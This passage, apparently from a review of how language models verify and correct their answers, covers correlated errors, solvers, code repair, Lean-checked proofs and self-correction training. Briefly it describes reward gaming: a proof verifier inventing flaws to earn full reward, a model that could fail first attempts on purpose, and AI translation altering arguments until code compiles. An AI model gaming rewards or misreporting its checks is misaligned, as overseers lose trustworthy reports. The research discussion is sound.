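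In a first trial, this check overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted and 12% of the right ones. Surviving the check was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.76, or about 1.15. The finished method accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that judged without seeing the original answer.

### Errors that recur in every sample

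In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that repeated checks are least likely to catch. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives at temperature zero and repeats in each of 15 random samples, with the same meaning but not necessarily the same wording. The model that always answers "Sydney" makes this kind of error.

In a test of nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. They made about as many self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, or slightly more, so these made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The models date from 2024, and the result may not extend to much stronger ones.

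Althoubi cited this study to show that semantic entropy, which relies on disagreement between samples, fails on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on these errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.67 to 0.85 at telling right answers from errors that varied, and 0.53 to 0.75 at telling them from self-consistent errors. A model's approval of its own answer is therefore weaker evidence when the error is one it always makes.

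Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activity. Combining this classifier with one trained on the original model raised the score for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. This seems to work because different models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

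### Errors that different models share

Other studies report much more overlap between models, partly because they measure something different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the wrong options at random. More accurate pairs matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

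These figures are compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. A second model that gets most questions right will rarely share an error with the first, even if the two always give the same answer when both are wrong. Shared errors still weaken verification, because a verifier that would give the same wrong answer itself will usually accept it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the cost of shared errors as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

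k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied as much evidence as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings, because the study treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

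Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% was only 17 problems, some of which may have had a wrong answer key or an answer that the grading program couldn't recognise. Ding found confident errors shared between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, and also lists flawed questions as a possible cause.

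Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, question whether choosing a different family helps much. Suppose two checkers accept shares f₁ and f₂ of wrong answers, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of wrong answers that both accept is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent checkers, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models on the same true and false claims, using classifiers applied to the models' internal activity to get each model's judgments. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

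The table shows what these correlations imply for two copies of the example verifier, assuming the correlation is the same among right answers as among wrong ones.

| Correlation | Right answers that pass both | Wrong answers that pass both | Likelihood ratio | Probability after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81.0% | 20.3% | 4.0 | 90% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 83.3% | 26.7% | 3.1 | 88% |
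| 0.36 (same family) | 84.2% | 29.2% | 2.9 | 87% |
| 1 (repeats) | 90.0% | 45.0% | 2.0 | 82% |

Using a second verifier from a different family would raise the probability by less than one point. A second verifier from the same family that passes only 20% of wrong answers would raise it to 92%. Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues fit this pattern. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, but the order reversed with a second type of classifier. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

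Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues had models judge answers that other models had written, so the results don't contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output. A verifier from a different model family is still a sensible choice if it is about as accurate.

Even a panel of different models can fail to add evidence. Iyengar analysed verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.84. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, which lowered the ratio to 1.79.

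A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common among the judges. If 60% of judges would accept a wrong answer, a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer judges accepted wrong answers, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the system had 64 answers to choose from.

### Whether rereading can add information

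There is a general argument that a model can't learn anything by rereading its own work. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use it to compare one model with a team of models that pass each other messages. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model has in view, and M a message computed from C. Because M depends on Y only through C,

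I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of a document can't reveal more about the answer than the document does. The same reasoning applies to a model that reviews its own answer. It computes the review from the question, its earlier text and its trained parameters, perhaps with some random numbers that have nothing to do with the answer. The review therefore can't contain any information about the right answer that was not already there. For an ideal reasoner who had drawn every possible conclusion from the question, it would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

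The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,633?" determines its answer, so in the theorem's sense there is nothing left to learn. Yet most people who read the question don't know the answer. Finding it takes many trial divisions, while checking a proposed answer of 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. For anyone who hasn't already factored the number, the result of that multiplication is strong evidence about whether the proposed answer is right.

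Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-improvement extracts "hidden knowledge" that the model has but can't easily reach, and creates no new information. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a complete answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability can be extremely hard. Choosing the most likely token at each step may miss that answer, because a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence. In their experiments, sampling 50 answers and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step. The method works only if good answers appear among the samples, and it fails if the model gives the highest probability to a wrong one.

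*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) generalises the point to any observer with limited computing power. Mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms they already have, and the program AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. In standard information theory, almost no information is gained in either case. The paper proposes a measure of information that depends on how much computation the observer can do, and by that measure computation can create information.

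*PACE* (2026) notes that the comparison between one model and a team also assumes an equal budget of tokens and a single model whose reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. Real models don't always meet the second condition. In the Chain-of-Verification tests, a model checked facts better when it couldn't see its draft. Hiding the draft wouldn't help an ideal reasoner, because it could ignore the draft anyway.

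The inequality therefore doesn't determine whether a second check is worthwhile, which depends on why the first answer was wrong. If the model skipped a step or lost track of a condition, more computation can supply what was missing. If it lacks a fact or has learned a false one, it will probably repeat the error. The results by Lu and colleagues broadly fit this division. Verification brought larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than in tests of factual or specialist knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

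## Checks that bring in outside information

A model that overlooks the leap year when it counts the days from 20 February to 10 March 2024 may overlook it again when it checks its answer. A calendar program given those dates returns 19 regardless of the model's mistake. When a program, solver, proof checker or retrieved document determines the result of a check, the model's errors no longer determine it, but they can still affect what the model submits. If the model enters 2023 by mistake, the program correctly returns 18 for that year, and the user gets a wrong answer that seems to have passed a check.

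CRITIC, a method from 2023, was an early attempt to build external tools into a revision loop. The model sent its draft to a tool, such as a search engine for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics, and used the result to criticise and revise the draft.

Looking things up seems to help, since RARR, which retrieves documents, did better than Chain-of-Verification in the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a retrieved document is useful only if it is relevant to the question, and the passages that Or's misdirected search tool fetched were not.

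### Solvers and logic programs

A solver is a program that finds solutions to a precisely stated problem. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested a loop in which a model writes the problem and a solver works on it:

1. The model translates a puzzle into Answer Set Programming, a language for rules and exceptions. A rule might state that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin.
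2. The solver returns the solutions that satisfy all the rules, reports that there are none, or returns an error message.
3. The model reads this output and either accepts the solution or rewrites the program and goes back to step 2.

Ishay and Lee gave five models 1,000 problems, including logic grids, unusual Sudokus, planning tasks and arguments with exceptions. The table shows average accuracy across the tests, and the share of accepted solutions that were wrong.

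| Model | Without solver | First program | After revisions | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.3% | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 63.4% | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.3% | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.3% | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% |
| Average | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% | – |

Access to a solver helped little on average until the models could revise their programs. With a single attempt, o4-mini did much worse with the solver than without it, because so many of its first programs were faulty. Revision raised the average from 54.6% to 78.0%.

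The last column shows the limits of this feedback. The solver works out what follows from the program, but it has no access to the original puzzle, so the model has to judge whether the solution fits the puzzle. DeepSeek V3 accepted solutions to 667 problems, and 249 of those solutions were wrong.

The loop was also much better at removing syntax errors than other mistakes. Ishay and Lee classified the failures of the four reasoning models on the logic grids and Sudokus. Revision cut the number of programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18, but the number that ran and produced a wrong solution, or none, barely changed, from 233 to 231. Some of the 231 probably had syntax errors at first, which hid the deeper mistakes. A syntax error message also usually points to the faulty line, while a report that no solution exists doesn't show which rule is wrong.

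The solver must also suit the problem. Ishay and Lee repeated the tests with a solver for a kind of logic that can't directly express rules that hold "unless there is evidence to the contrary". On one set of problems that depend on such rules, accuracy was 35.8%, when guessing would have scored about 33%. Accuracy was 92.9% with Answer Set Programming and 59.0% for the models alone.

### Programs and their tests

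In programming, the feedback is usually the error message from a failed test. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) calls compiler failures "a particularly strong signal" that code will not work. It also describes early research in which knowing that a program had failed was often not enough for models to repair it, and they did substantially better only when GPT-4 or an expert programmer explained the error.

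Newer models need less help to repair their code. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four repair attempts on short Python problems, with only the error message as feedback. All seven improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of problems and 16 to 30 on the other. The first two attempts produced 76% to 95% of the gains.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain. Its success rate rose from 63.8% to 86.8% after one repair, then to 91.8%, 93.4% and 93.8%. That means it corrected 64% of its failed programs in the first round, 38% of the remaining ones in the second, 20% in the third and 6% in the fourth. The correction rate probably fell because the model repaired the easy failures first. If it had stayed at 64%, the success rate would have reached 99%.

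How often models repaired an error also depended on its kind. They repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave the wrong output. The message for an undefined name identifies what is missing, but a wrong output could come from anywhere in the program's logic.

Arimbur's loop stopped when a program passed the tests that also determined its score, so the measured corruption rate had to be zero. Gains are likely to be smaller for users whose tests are incomplete.

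Some apparent repair is also just the model receiving its instructions late. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, compared two versions of a programming tool, one of which included the tests in its first prompt. The first repair raised that version's completion rate by only 5%, but it raised the rate of the version without them almost tenfold, because its models had learned from the test results what the program was supposed to do. Across five tools and three inexpensive models, most of the achievable gain came in the first three or four repairs, and repairs after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing.

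*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 53% of the total gain in tests passed coming from the first repair. A failed program was 36 times as likely to be repaired successfully if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. When every first attempt failed, repair rarely worked. This suggests that the feedback mostly helped models with tasks they could already do some of the time, where a fresh attempt might also have succeeded.

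In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, models that saw only the latest criticism submitted the same wrong program for ten attempts. The share was about 49% when the models saw the full history of their attempts. These answers were stable even though the models kept receiving evidence that they were wrong. Showing the full history did not raise the recovery rate, and on a set of competition problems it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points.

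### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A proof checker examines every step of a proof, whereas tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. The strongest example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading.

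*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof must pass the kernel. The kernel rejects a proof that contains even one invalid step, however convincing the rest is. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code, no matter how often Claude made mistakes along the way.

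The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after confirming four things:

- *The statement is right.* Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
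- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a proof that assumes something it should have proved, because Lean would list the assumption as an extra axiom.

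Only people can confirm the first of the four points. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean checks only the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone states this in Lean for all natural numbers, the formal statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

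People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. Adding a condition that no numbers satisfy would be more dangerous, because the theorem would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof that established nothing about Fermat's equation.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a journal more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier. Other statements are harder to check. The Xena post discusses a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

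The code may also prove less than readers assume. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper gives a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

A written proof can differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it, even when both claim the same theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until the code compiles. The Lean theorem still holds, but that doesn't show that the written argument is sound.

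For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean code is itself the proof, so this gap does not affect its correctness. But 17 million lines of code are hard for people to learn from, and mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could fully explain it. Rubinstein's readable guide, written with AI's help, was 265 pages long in its 22 November draft and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

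Proof checkers can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a bug let a false proof through Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed it and have since added a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This is recursive verification in the strict sense. The guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) adds that the software used to build con-leche could contain bugs. The developers also translated con-leche into another programming language, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

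Agreement among several checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement among several language models, because the checkers are less likely to share an error. But the checkers all receive the same formal statement, so adding more of them can't reveal that the statement is wrong.

### When a model doesn't use the evidence

A model can receive the right answer and still fail to use it. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, that draws a box around the part of an image a phrase describes, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". After each attempt, the system drew the model's box on the image in red and told the model to look for errors and correct them.

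The drawing only displays the model's own answer, so it adds no outside information. In a model without special training, the loop lowered accuracy from 79.6% for the first box to 17.0% for the third. Tripathy and Krishnan then trained two versions to revise their boxes, but accuracy still fell, from 79.6% to 64.0% in one and from 79.4% to 73.9% in the other. An earlier version of the paper reported an improvement to 82.0%, but only because it used the answer key to select the best of the three boxes for each image.

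To bring in outside information, the researchers then drew the correct box on the image instead of the model's own. They scored the model's next box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The first trained version scored 0.63 with its own box on the image and 0.64 with the correct one. The other version went from 0.67 to 0.68. When the first box had missed the object, showing the correct box corrected the miss in only 14% to 18% of cases, compared with 11% to 13% when the model saw its own box again.

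A deliberately wrong box lowered the scores to 0.55 and 0.61, even though the model didn't copy it, so Tripathy and Krishnan go too far in concluding that the model does not read the drawn evidence at all. The set-up also gave grounds for rejecting the correct box, because the model's earlier coordinates were still in the text and the instruction was to find errors in the red box, with no indication that the box might be right. Putting the right answer in view was not enough to correct this model's mistakes, but the test covered only one small model and 505 images. Larger models, or a model told that the box came from a reliable source, might do better.

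## Training models to verify and correct themselves

Training a model to revise its answers doesn't guarantee that the revisions will help. Tripathy and Krishnan trained the box-drawing model to revise, but it still lost accuracy when it did. Much depends on what the training rewards. For example, a model can learn to leave every answer unchanged, which makes its answers stable but doesn't correct any errors.

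### Why imitation was not enough

One approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to reproduce them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. After the model attempted each problem, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error.

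The team built two sets of examples from the model's own output. One contained exchanges in which a wrong first answer became right, and the other paired wrong answers with right ones. The team also made a version of each set with added examples in which both answers were right. The table compares the results with those of SCoRe, the method the team developed next. The correction and corruption rates are calculated from the team's reported counts of changed answers.

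| Training | First answer | Second answer | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
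| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training on successful corrections made the model change right answers to wrong ones more often, probably because every example began with a wrong answer and none showed a right answer being kept. Adding examples in which both attempts were right removed most of this effect, but it also made the model less likely to change any answer. In one case, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on the second attempt.

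The mistakes in the training data also became outdated as the model changed. During training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own current errors.

### SCoRe: two attempts and a reward for improvement

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore trains on the mistakes it currently makes. The rewards came from an answer key, which was needed only during training.

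Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the model to correct itself. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, the model could earn as much reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it as by learning to correct errors.

SCoRe makes that strategy less attractive by training in two stages:

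1. *Separate the attempts.* The model earns a reward for a right second answer and a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. It can't gain much by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it in the second.
2. *Reward improvement.* The model earns a reward for each right answer, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally greater than 1.

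If α is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns 3 points in total, and giving the right answer twice earns 2. Two wrong answers earn nothing, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 1 point. The model could in principle exploit this by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, but there is no sign that it did, since its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

In one example, the model had to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first solution, it multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, which left 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and correctly answered 3.

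SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points, which is the paper's main result. Most of this gain came from stopping revision from lowering accuracy, since the original model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt and the trained one gained 4.4. The trained model corrected a larger share of its wrong answers and changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. As a result, the first-attempt accuracy below which revision helps rose from about 24% to 86%.

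Removing the bonus reduced the gain from 4.4 points to 2.6, and skipping the first stage reduced it to 2.2. With 500 test problems, those differences amount to only nine and eleven problems. The method also worked for programming, where Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second.

Revision also raised accuracy more than extra attempts did. When the model wrote 32 independent solutions per problem, taking a majority vote among them raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When it wrote 16 solutions and revised each one, accuracy rose by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds might be less effective.

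### Training a model to judge its answers

SCoRe rewards correct answers but doesn't require the model to say whether an answer is correct. Several later methods also reward that judgement, usually as a side task while the model learns to solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on judgement alone.

In each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program compared them with the answer key. The researchers discarded malformed answers and problems that the model never solved, then selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from many problems. The model read a problem with one of its own answers and judged whether the answer was right. It earned a reward for judging correctly, but not for solving problems.

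The table compares this with ordinary training on solving problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. The last column shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Trained to | Average score | Tokens per solution | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
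| Qwen2.5 3B | solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. Chen and colleagues believe that these models check their work only when they detect a possible error. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions and had the models continue from there. The models trained to judge reached the right answer more often. But their solutions may be shorter simply because this training did not reward the long working that can help solve hard problems.

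Some losses also don't show up in the averages. On one contest, the 7B model scored 18.1% after training to solve but 11.7% after training to judge. Alternating between the two tasks worked best for that model and raised its average to 40.3%.

Chen and colleagues argue that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model a better judge. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model's accuracy as a judge rose from 64.5% to 68.8% when it learned to solve problems, almost as much as when it learned to judge. All three are Qwen models, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Learning to judge may therefore not explain all of the gains in problem-solving.

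### A checker for the checker

An answer key isn't enough to score a proof, because every step has to be valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the verifier, to score proofs. Mathematicians graded proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The verifier read each proof, listed its flaws and predicted the grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

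Under this reward, a verifier can correctly predict 0.5 for a proof, justify the grade with a flaw that doesn't exist, and still earn full marks. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws are real and justify the grade. The team trained it on mathematicians' grades of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade supported by an invented flaw could earn nothing.

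The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to earn high scores from it, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Next, the team trained a model to write proofs and assess them. At first, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

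0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment is the accuracy of the predicted grade multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model identifies its flaws and 0 if the model rates it as perfect. The model therefore scores highest by finding and fixing flaws before it submits a proof.

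As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded examples. The team automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every report of a flaw. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reports, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely.

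For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

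These results are strong evidence for the system as a whole, because people outside the training loop judged the proofs, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. Shao and colleagues also report that the model usually identified the real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust an answer.

### Rewarding rising confidence

In *Recursive Think-Answer Process for LLMs and VLMs*, Lee, Chee and Ro (2026) trained models to answer in several rounds, using a confidence score to guide the training. A copy of the model, trained on right and wrong answers, produces this score by estimating from 0 to 1 how likely an answer is to be right.

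During training, the model writes up to four rounds of reasoning and answers, and the system ignores everything after the first correct answer. A confidence scorer rates each round. The model receives the usual rewards for correctness, format and length, plus one when its confidence score rises from one round to the next and another when the last score is at least 0.55. After training, the model runs without the scorer, and its own output determines whether it continues.

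The method raised the average score of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small Microsoft reasoning model, from 69.7% to 75.8% on five tests. Part of that gain probably came from the extra rounds, since the model reached 72.5% with four rounds but without this training.

When Lee and colleagues removed the reward for correctness and kept the confidence rewards, the average fell to 56.1%, far below the model's starting average. Although the scorer was trained on correct labels, its scores were a poor substitute for those labels as a reward.

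Even with an answer key, a model can reach the right answer without adequately justifying it, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem starts with 2,025 random numbers in a circle. Every second, each number changes to the largest of itself and its two neighbours, and the question is how many distinct values remain on average after 100 seconds. The model answered 2025/201, then 2025/100, then 2025/101. The last answer is right, but the model justified it by citing a "well-known result" that it did not prove.

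### Does written rechecking change answers?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" as they work, but these phrases do not by themselves show that a model has corrected itself. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether the answer changes. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used a language model to find every point at which a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted the text between two such points as a reflection and compared the answers before and after it.

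More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced a correct answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including the many that followed a right answer, so it doesn't measure how often reflection corrects a wrong one. The gain in accuracy is the better measure, and it is small but real. Kang and colleagues also tested stopping a model early once it had produced plausible answers. This used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, about as much as reflection had raised it.

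Models reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that much of the reflection consists of rechecking intermediate results.

Training on reflections can still help. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first, second or a later answer, up to the sixth, and trained two small models on them, keeping the total amount of text the same for each cutoff. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Later corrections accounted for only 0.3 points of that gain, and the rest came from better first answers.

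These counts begin only after a model reaches a complete answer, so they miss errors it fixes before then. *AhaPro* (2026) points out that a model may also reinterpret a clue or build a better explanation before its answer changes.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a solution. They used GPT-4o to label more than a million solutions, most of them by small models that they had trained on mathematics and puzzles. In mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters changed strategy in 2.6% of its solutions. It was right in 14% of those and 33% of the others.

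Much of that gap arose because the model changed strategy more often on hard problems. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about eight. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing strategy causes errors, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already failing.

Asking the same model to reconsider its answers worked better, raising its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and made about 23% of its right ones wrong. Revision at those rates helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 51%, so this result is weak evidence about strong models. Lu and colleagues found that the strongest model families they tested gained almost nothing from a further check.

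### When agreement becomes the reward

All of these training methods rely on answer keys or human grades, which are scarce for new or difficult problems. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding a model when its answers agree with each other, because checking agreement requires neither keys nor grades, and answers that agree are often correct.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the third and hardest set, the model improved for about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse.

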